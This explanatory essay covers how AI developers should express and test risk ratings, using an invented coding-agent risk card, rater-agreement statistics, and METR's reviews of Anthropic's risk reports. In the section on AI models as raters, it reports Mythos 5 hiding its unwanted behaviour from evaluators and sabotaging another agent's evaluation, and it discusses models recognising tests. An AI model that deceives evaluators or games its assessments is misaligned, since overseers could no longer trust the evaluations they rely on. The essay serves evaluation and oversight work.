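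Most of this work concerns consumer goods, so the effect may be larger or smaller for AI risk, but the remedies take so little effort that they are worth using anyway. The company should print the most important gaps beside the score, because a reader who has already formed an opinion may never open the appendix. It should also use the same headings for every agent and write "none" where it has no evidence. A manager comparing two cards will then see "Outside tests: none" next to "Outside tests: three". If the untested agent's card left out that heading, she might not notice that the tests were missing. She could also write down the three things she most wants to know before reading either card.

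### From risk report to headline

Many people will learn about a rating from the news, and journalists have to shorten what the rater wrote. In its August 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" out of caution. Axios's headline began "Anthropic sees AI risks rising". The article gave both levels and mentioned recent cybersecurity incidents, but omitted Anthropic's view that "very low" was probably still justified.

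Axios also quoted Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before, but introduced the quotation only with "Regarding Model 2", the name of an unreleased model, so readers couldn't tell which assessment Anthropic meant. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the quotation follows Anthropic's judgement that AI had not yet doubled the pace of AI progress. Someone who read only the Axios article could easily think Anthropic had become less confident in its misalignment rating.

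The two outlets also differed on how serious the rated harm was. Axios wrote of "the most serious harms", while SiliconANGLE put misalignment among the "smaller hazards". SiliconANGLE wrote that the speed-up in AI research "is not believed to be a risk", although Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research as low rather than nonexistent.

Anthropic could have prevented some of this by giving the levels percentages. Without them, journalists had only two similar phrases to compare. In experiments by Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021), people passed on messages from official documents, and numbers were more likely than words to be passed on accurately. Anthropic could also have opened with two sentences for journalists to copy: "We have raised the level because we are less certain. Our arguments probably still support 'very low'."

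Letters and colours are even easier to repeat without explaining what they mean. The Future of Life Institute prints a key to its letter grades beside its scorecard, and the date it stopped collecting evidence. Both are good practice, but the page doesn't report how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute also lists improvements that could raise each company's score, but doesn't say by how much.

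The invented company could colour its levels, as long as it prints the level's name and percentages inside the coloured box. About one man in twelve has difficulty telling some colours apart, usually reds and greens. Readers might also take a green box to mean that nobody needs to do anything.

### A one-page card for the coding agent

The company can now put its rating on one page. As before, the case and its figures are invented.

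| Heading | New coding agent |
|---|---|
| Risk | The agent causes outsiders at least $10 million of damage in total, through its own mistakes, misuse or hijacking |
| Period | 12 months from 1 January |
| Rating | Moderate (1% to 10%) |
| Overall chance of damage | About 2%, and probably between 1% and 4% (calculated as 2.3%) |
| Most likely level | Low (0.1% to just under 1%) |
| Chance that each level is right | Very low 25%, low 50%, moderate 20%, high 5% |
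| Confidence in the rating | Low. Our own engineers wrote all 400 tests, and our five raters did not all agree |
| Why not low? | The agent ran six destructive commands in tests that its makers wrote, so we can't put the chance of a high risk below 1% |
| Why not high? | Engineers review the agent's work and would probably catch most destructive commands |
| What would change the estimate? | **Outside test, by 31 March.** If the agent uses any file or account outside its permissions in 200 tasks, we will raise the estimate to about 8%. If it doesn't, we will lower it to about 1% and order a second test before changing the rating. **Customers' logs, by 30 April.** If they show a destructive command that nobody caught, we will raise the estimate to about 7%. If they show none, we will lower it to 0.8% and the rating to low |
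| What don't we know? | How the agent does in an outside test, because nobody has run one. What it does for customers, because they haven't shared their logs. Whether it behaves better when it recognises a test, because nobody can reliably measure this |
| What are we doing? | An engineer will approve every change to customers' systems. The 2% doesn't count this new safeguard |
| Basis | Version 2 of our scale, with evidence up to 15 December |

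The figures after each trigger assume that the other result is still unknown, so if the outside test goes badly in March, the company will have to recalculate what the logs could show. The card is also a draft that can't be published until the engineers test the agent's latest version.

The rating can be "moderate" even though the most likely level is "low", because it takes into account the smaller chance that the agent is more dangerous. Suppose there were 100 agents, and the raters knew the same things about each of them as they know about this one. They would expect 75 to be low-risk or very low-risk, 20 to be moderate and 5 to be high. Over a year, about two of the 100 would cause $10 million of damage. Most of that danger would come from the five high-risk agents, and the raters can't tell whether this agent is one of them. An insurer should therefore price in a 2% chance of the damage,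 even though "low" is the best guess for the agent's level.

The company bases its rating on the overall chance, 2%, so it prints "moderate". Another company could reasonably define the rating as the most likely level and print "low (0.1% to 1%)", but it would have to print the 2% just as prominently and base its precautions on that number.

The card rounds 2.3% to "about 2%" because the raters' method isn't precise enough to justify the decimal. Moving one of their 20 counters from "high" to "moderate" would lower the overall chance to 0.9%, and moving one the other way would raise it to 3.6%. The range of 1% to 4% comes from these two calculations. The 2.3% appears in brackets only so that readers can check the arithmetic.

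A careless company with the same evidence might publish this:

> We rate the coding agent LOW RISK (green), with a score of 2.05 out of 4. We are fairly confident that the risk is low. The agent passed 98.5% of our safety tests. We will review this score if anything significant changes.

| Wording | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "LOW RISK" | It names no harm, period or percentage, and it gives the most likely level without the 2% overall chance |
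| "(green)" | There is no key, so readers have to guess what the colour means |
| "2.05 out of 4" | The raters numbered the levels 1 to 4 and averaged them, as if each step meant the same increase in danger. The two decimals make this look like a measurement |
| "fairly confident that the risk is low" | It runs confidence and level together, and it overstates the confidence |
| "some uncertainty remains" | This is the kind of vague caveat that lowered trust in the experiments, and it gives no range or cause |
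| "passed 98.5% of our safety tests" | It hides that the six failures were destructive commands and that the agent's makers wrote the tests |
| "if anything significant changes" | There is no observation, date or size, so the company can decide later what counts |
| No list of gaps | Readers may not notice that no outsider has tested the agent |

The careless version does have the advantage of being short. A company dashboard or a news report may have no room for thirteen rows, so the company should write its own short version instead of leaving someone else to cut the card down:

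> The agent's risk is moderate, with about a 2% chance of causing outsiders $10 million of damage in the next 12 months. We have low confidence in this estimate because no outsider has tested the agent, so the risk could be higher or lower.

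## Testing whether ratings are reliable

The coding agent's card is easy to read, but the level on it could still be wrong. The company can test its ratings by having several people rate the same risks separately, by asking outsiders to review the evidence, and by comparing the ratings with later events.

### Do raters agree?

Suppose two of the company's raters, Ana and Ben, separately rate the same 100 risks. None of the risks is very low, so they use only three levels. The company and the ratings are invented.

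| | Ben: low | Ben: moderate | Ben: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: low | 40 | 9 | 1 | 50 |
| Ana: moderate | 8 | 18 | 4 | 30 |
| Ana: high | 2 | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The two raters choose the same level for 40 + 18 + 15 = 73 of the 100 risks, but they would agree on some risks by chance. Each rates half of the risks low, so if they assigned levels at random in the same proportions, they would both choose "low" about 25 times. They would also agree on "moderate" about 9 times and on "high" about 4 times, for a total of about 38 agreements. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved, which here is (73 − 38) ÷ (100 − 38), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

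Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, although "low" against "high" is a worse disagreement than "low" against "moderate". Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

> weighted kappa = 1 − (actual penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

Suppose the penalty is 1 point when the raters are one level apart and 2 points when they are two levels apart. Ana and Ben are one level apart 24 times and two levels apart 3 times, so their penalty is 24 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 30. Random ratings would put them one level apart about 42 times and two levels apart about 20 times, for a penalty of about 82. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 30 ÷ 82, or about 0.63.

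Researchers often square the distance instead, so that a two-level disagreement counts as 4 points. That gives 1 − 36 ÷ 122, or 0.70. The company could report 0.56, 0.63 or 0.70 for the same ratings, so it should state which weights it used. Both sets of weights also treat the levels as evenly spaced. They give the same penalty for confusing low with moderate as for confusing moderate with high, although the second mistake involves about ten times as much danger on the company's scale.

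Papers describe the same kappa values in different words. *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments* calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* calls the same two ranges "fair" and "good".

Kappa can also be very low when nearly every risk gets the same level, even if the raters usually agree. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate the same 92 of 100 risks low. Of the other eight, Ana rates four moderate and four low, and Ben does the reverse. They agree 92% of the time, but chance alone would give about 92.3%, so kappa is slightly below zero. This matters for AI developers because their published ratings of catastrophic risk are mostly "very low" or "low". A developer can make the test more informative by including some invented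 cases that are clearly dangerous, and it should publish the full table of ratings beside the statistic.

In software security, trained raters can disagree with one another and with their own earlier ratings. Security teams score the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has levels from "low" to "critical". The rater answers a fixed set of questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score. According to the guidance, the score shouldn't depend on who does the scoring. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) tested this with 196 professional users. They answered three of the questions inconsistently: whether an attacker can strike over a network, whether the victim has to do something such as click a link, and whether the damage extends beyond the flawed component. They disagreed even about the top two types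 of flaw on a 2022 list of dangerous software weaknesses. When 59 of the users later rated the same flaws again, 68% of them gave different severity ratings.

Two of these answers can change the level. In a typical cross-site scripting flaw, an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. Under CVSS version 3.1, the flaw might score 5.4 ("medium") if the rater decides that the victim has to click something and that the damage stays within the website. It would score 7.2 ("high") if the rater decides that no click is necessary and that the visitor's browser counts as a separate component. Professionals make these two judgements differently, so their scores can differ even though the formula is exact.

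Agreement on GRADE, the medical system for rating certainty, depends partly on who does the rating. For *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, one reviewer was paired with each of three colleagues, and kappa for the pairs' GRADE ratings was 0.5, 0.75 and 1.00. The average of 0.75 passed the researchers' threshold of 0.6, but the first pair fell below it. The same pairs averaged 0.92 when they used a checklist to judge how well other researchers had carried out their reviews.

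A company can borrow from the design of these studies when it plans its own test. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had two reviewers independently grade evidence from three large reviews of 48, 66 and 75 studies. The test covered 29 comparisons between treatments and 12 outcomes, which the researchers had judged clinically important in advance. Choosing the cases beforehand stops a company from testing its raters only on easy ones. The GRADE checklist study, which had seven reviewers, calculated weighted kappa for each question on the checklist instead of only for the final rating. A company that does this can see which question needs a better anchor.

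Training can help raters agree, but perhaps only with people who had the same training. In the study of Cochrane reviews (summaries of medical evidence), the outside reviewers practised on ten trials, discussed their ratings and met regularly. Their judgements still agreed poorly with those of the original Cochrane reviewers. A company whose five raters talk every day should therefore include a rater from elsewhere when it checks reliability. Agreement with that rater still wouldn't show that the ratings are correct, because all the raters may be relying on the same misleading test results.

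### AI models as raters

An AI model can rate thousands of cases for less than the cost of one human panel, and the company can easily ask it to rate the same case twice. Tests of AI ratings often find problems. In 2025, Rajarshi Haldar and Julia Hockenmaier found that AI models judging text quality often scored the same text differently on different runs. Evangelia Spiliopoulou and her colleagues compared nine AI judges with human experts the same year, and found that some of the models scored their own writing, and writing by related models, higher than its quality justified. Zailong Tian and colleagues found that AI judges tended to state more confidence than their accuracy warranted.

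These experiments tested judgements of text rather than of risk, and developers have since replaced many of the models used. Newer models may be more consistent. But consistency alone isn't enough, because a model that rates every agent "low" is perfectly consistent and still useless. Running the same model a hundred times also doesn't produce a hundred independent ratings, because every run can repeat the same mistake.

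A risk rater may also have to judge models that try to influence their own ratings. In one experiment, several of Anthropic's agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Mythos 5 hid its unwanted behaviour from the evaluation and made another agent's evaluation worse. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic told American regulators that AI systems assigned to assess other models had misbehaved. The experiment was controlled, and companies write legal filings to list everything that could go wrong, so neither source shows how often AI raters are dishonest. Both still give good reason not to let a model be the only judge of itself.

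In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and recording how the developer set up the test. Anthropic also warns that small design choices, such as the order of the answer options, can change safety test results. The invented company could give its AI rater 50 cases that human experts have already rated, run each case several times, reverse the list of levels in half of the runs and remove the developers' names. It could then compare the AI rater's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with one another. If the AI rater's stated confidence is 90% but its ratings match the experts' only 70% of the time, the company should ignore or adjust that confidence.

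*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which relies on this kind of rating to estimate how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Anthropic's own models make the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human involved). At AL3, AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic reports that AL4 work rose from under 1% of the total in February 2026 to 26% in August, that more than 90% was at AL3 or above, and that none had reached AL5.

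The 26% is a share of the work, so it avoids the problem of averaging ordinal levels. But it depends on where the rater draws the line between "large portions" and "most", and between "close direction" and "supervision". Suppose the model rated 64% of the work AL3, but it had rated one in ten true AL3 tasks a level too high and made no other mistakes. The true share of AL4 work would then be about 19% rather than 26%.

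A constant error of this kind would be less of a problem for the trend, because it would also have inflated the February figure, which was below 1%. A change in the records would be a bigger problem. For example, if engineers started writing "Claude did this" in Slack more often, the index could rise even if they worked the same way as before.

It is also hard to guess which way a biased rater would push this index. A high figure makes Anthropic's product look impressive, but also makes the company look closer to a danger it has warned about. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations check the measurements. They could start by rating a few hundred of the same tasks without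 seeing the model's answers, then publish the table of agreement.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can find mistakes that everyone inside a company shares, if they see enough of the evidence. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, when it published *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Its later reviews show that an outsider can accept a rating while rejecting much of the argument for it.

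In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and rated it "very low". In May, METR agreed with the level but concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, the way Anthropic framed it and the lack of detail in the answer options. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

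METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Suppose the invented company asks ten engineers whether its agent could replace them. Nine say no and one doesn't answer, but the company reports ten "no" answers. Ten real "no" answers from a random sample would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 26% of all engineers saying yes, and nine would be compatible with up to 28%. The miscount makes little difference to the statistics, and the small sample is the bigger problem. But readers can't check the original forms, so a mistake like this gives them a reason to doubt other counts they can't check.

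According to METR, Anthropic's argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR would probably have disagreed with "very low" if it had only had the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. So the level was probably correct, but the evidence in Anthropic's report wasn't enough to support it.

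The distinction between a correct level and a sound argument for it matters most when the next model is rated. A survey that would produce "very low" for almost any model gives correct ratings only until raters assess a dangerous one. A well-supported level can also be wrong, for instance if the raters reason carefully from a false claim that a safeguard is working. Reviewers should therefore give separate verdicts on the level and the argument, and say whether they relied on evidence that wasn't in the report.

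In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's rating of the risk that Opus 4.6 would act against human intentions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried that Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's tests, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR wrote that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

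Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August misalignment rating using only Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only a company's report can test its reasoning and compare it with the public text, but they can't easily find a problem that the company overlooked or left out. After feedback from Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved part of their method. METR expects the terms of future reviews to be different.

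Anthropic has since offered better terms for some of METR's work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees would get company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can redact material such as customer data and some details of how its models work.

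### A rating close to a threshold

METR also had extensive access for a separate 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In November it published the result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and a review of the August risk report's section on automated research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

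In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true factor might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was accurate, but it made an estimate just below two look like a clear "no". When an estimate is this close to a threshold, the company should publish it.

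The later data don't settle the matter either, because the confidence interval includes values above and below two. Test scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Individual productivity differs from the company's overall progress, since ten experiments that are ready to run may still have to wait for the same computers. But the gap between 12 and 1.9 supports METR's caution about surveys.

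Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described this evidence as confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

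Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one sceptic found the assessment "missing too much" to be convincing. Critics also question how well METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it depends on the company's cooperation. This concern is reasonable because a reviewer who expects to need access again next year has a motive to soften its criticism. METR's criticisms of the survey and of "not yet by a factor of 2" suggest that it hasn't done so much so far. Still, readers have to trust METR on much of the evidence, and there is no second reviewer whose ratings they can compare with METR's. If Anthropic brings in evaluators from several organisations as planned, each should record its own level before seeing the others' ratings, so that the public can see how far they agree.

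### Why a quiet year proves little

Waiting a year to see whether the harm occurs is a weak test of a rating, because typical low-risk and moderate-risk agents would both very probably go that long without causing outsiders $10 million of damage. For the same reason, a year without that much damage is weak grounds for lowering a rating.

The company would need hundreds of similar ratings to test the level properly. Suppose it rates many agents low, meaning that each has less than a 1% chance of causing the damage within a year. If every agent's true chance were 1%, the probability that none of N agents caused the damage would be 0.99ᴺ, which falls below 5% when N reaches 299. The company would therefore need 299 agents to go a year without causing the damage before it could reject a typical risk of 1% or more at the usual 95% standard. The same test for "very low" would need 2,995 agents.

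Correct ratings could easily fail this test. If each of the 299 agents had a true risk of 0.3%, there would be about a 41% chance that none of them caused the damage. The company would do better to rate about 770 agents and allow up to three incidents. Agents with a true risk of 0.3% would then pass about 80% of the time, and agents with a true risk of 1% less than 5% of the time.

These numbers assume that the agents fail independently. If all 299 run on the same AI model, a single flaw could affect them all, and a year without failures might mean only that nobody has found the flaw yet. Credit-rating agencies had this problem with mortgage-backed securities before 2008. Many top-rated securities lost money together because the same fall in house prices affected them all. Normally, though, agencies rate enough borrowers to compare levels with later defaults. Even an agency that attaches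 no percentages to its levels can check whether borrowers with worse ratings default more often.

A company with only a few agents can test the steps of its argument instead. The coding agent ran a destructive command in 1.5% of its test tasks. At the same rate, 10,000 real tasks would produce about 150 such commands, and chance would rarely move the total outside 126 to 174. A total of 400 would show within weeks that the tests had been too easy, long before anyone suffered $10 million of damage. A total near 150 would support that part of the argument, but it wouldn't show that engineers catch the commands or that the backups work.

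A quiet period is also more informative if the rated event would have happened quickly. METR used the first weeks of public access to Opus 4.6 as evidence in both of its reviews from the first half of 2026. If the model had been able to automate a whole field of research, some of its many users would probably have shown this fairly soon, so the lack of any reports of this was useful evidence that it could not. The lack of a catastrophe was much weaker evidence of low risk, because even a model with a 10% chance of causing one each year would have a 98% chance of getting through its first eight weeks without one.

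### Scoring forecasts of the next rating

The company can get quicker feedback by asking raters to forecast the level it will publish next year. Suppose one forecaster gives "very low" 25%, "low" 50%, "moderate" 20% and "high" 5%. The agent's card happens to give the same percentages, but for the true level of risk rather than the level the company will publish.

The ranked probability score measures how far such a forecast was from the result. The company adds up the probabilities from the lowest level, compares each running total with what happened, squares the differences and adds them:

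> score = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + (F₃ − O₃)²

Here F₁ is the forecast chance of "very low", F₂ is the chance of "low" or below, and F₃ is the chance of "moderate" or below. Each O is 1 if the published level falls within that group and 0 if it doesn't. The total for all four levels is always 1, so the company can leave it out. If the company publishes "low", the calculation looks like this:

| Group of levels | Forecast (F) | Result (O) | Squared difference |
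|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Low or below | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Moderate or below | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Score | | | 0.1275, or about 0.13 |

Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Some forecasters divide the total by the number of boundaries between levels (three here), so scores are comparable only if everyone calculates them the same way.

A bolder forecaster gives the four levels 15%, 80%, 5% and 0%. The two forecasters would get these scores:

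| Level published next year | Cautious forecaster (25/50/20/5) | Bold forecaster (15/80/5/0) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Low | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Moderate | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| High | 1.53 | 1.93 |

The bold forecaster does slightly better if the level is "low" and considerably worse if it is "moderate". If those were the only possible results, the bold forecast would score better on average only if "low" came up more than about 74% of the time. One year's result therefore can't show which forecaster is better, but a few dozen forecasts for different agents might.

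The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the cautious forecaster believes her own percentages, she can expect an average score of about 0.42. Publishing the bolder percentages to look more certain would worsen her expected score to about 0.48.

The ranked probability score also penalises distant mistakes more than near ones, unlike a score that treats the levels as unrelated categories. Suppose two people both give "low" an 80% chance, but the first puts the remaining 20% on "moderate" and the second puts it on "high". If the company publishes "low", they receive penalties of 0.04 and 0.08. Like weighted kappa, though, the score gives every step between levels the same weight, so a company that cares most about missing a "high" should report those misses separately.

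A good score shows that a forecaster can predict the company's ratings, but those ratings may be wrong about the danger. If the company relies on the same flawed tests every year and always publishes "low", a forecaster who gives "low" a probability of 100% will get a perfect score even if the agent becomes more dangerous. A rater who forecasts next year's level and also helps to choose it can make her own forecast come true.

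The company can reduce this problem by scoring the forecasts against a level chosen by outsiders who have new evidence and haven't seen the forecasts. For the coding agent, the outside tester and a panel from another firm could choose that level after reading the customers' logs. They could be wrong too, but they would be less likely to repeat the company's mistakes.
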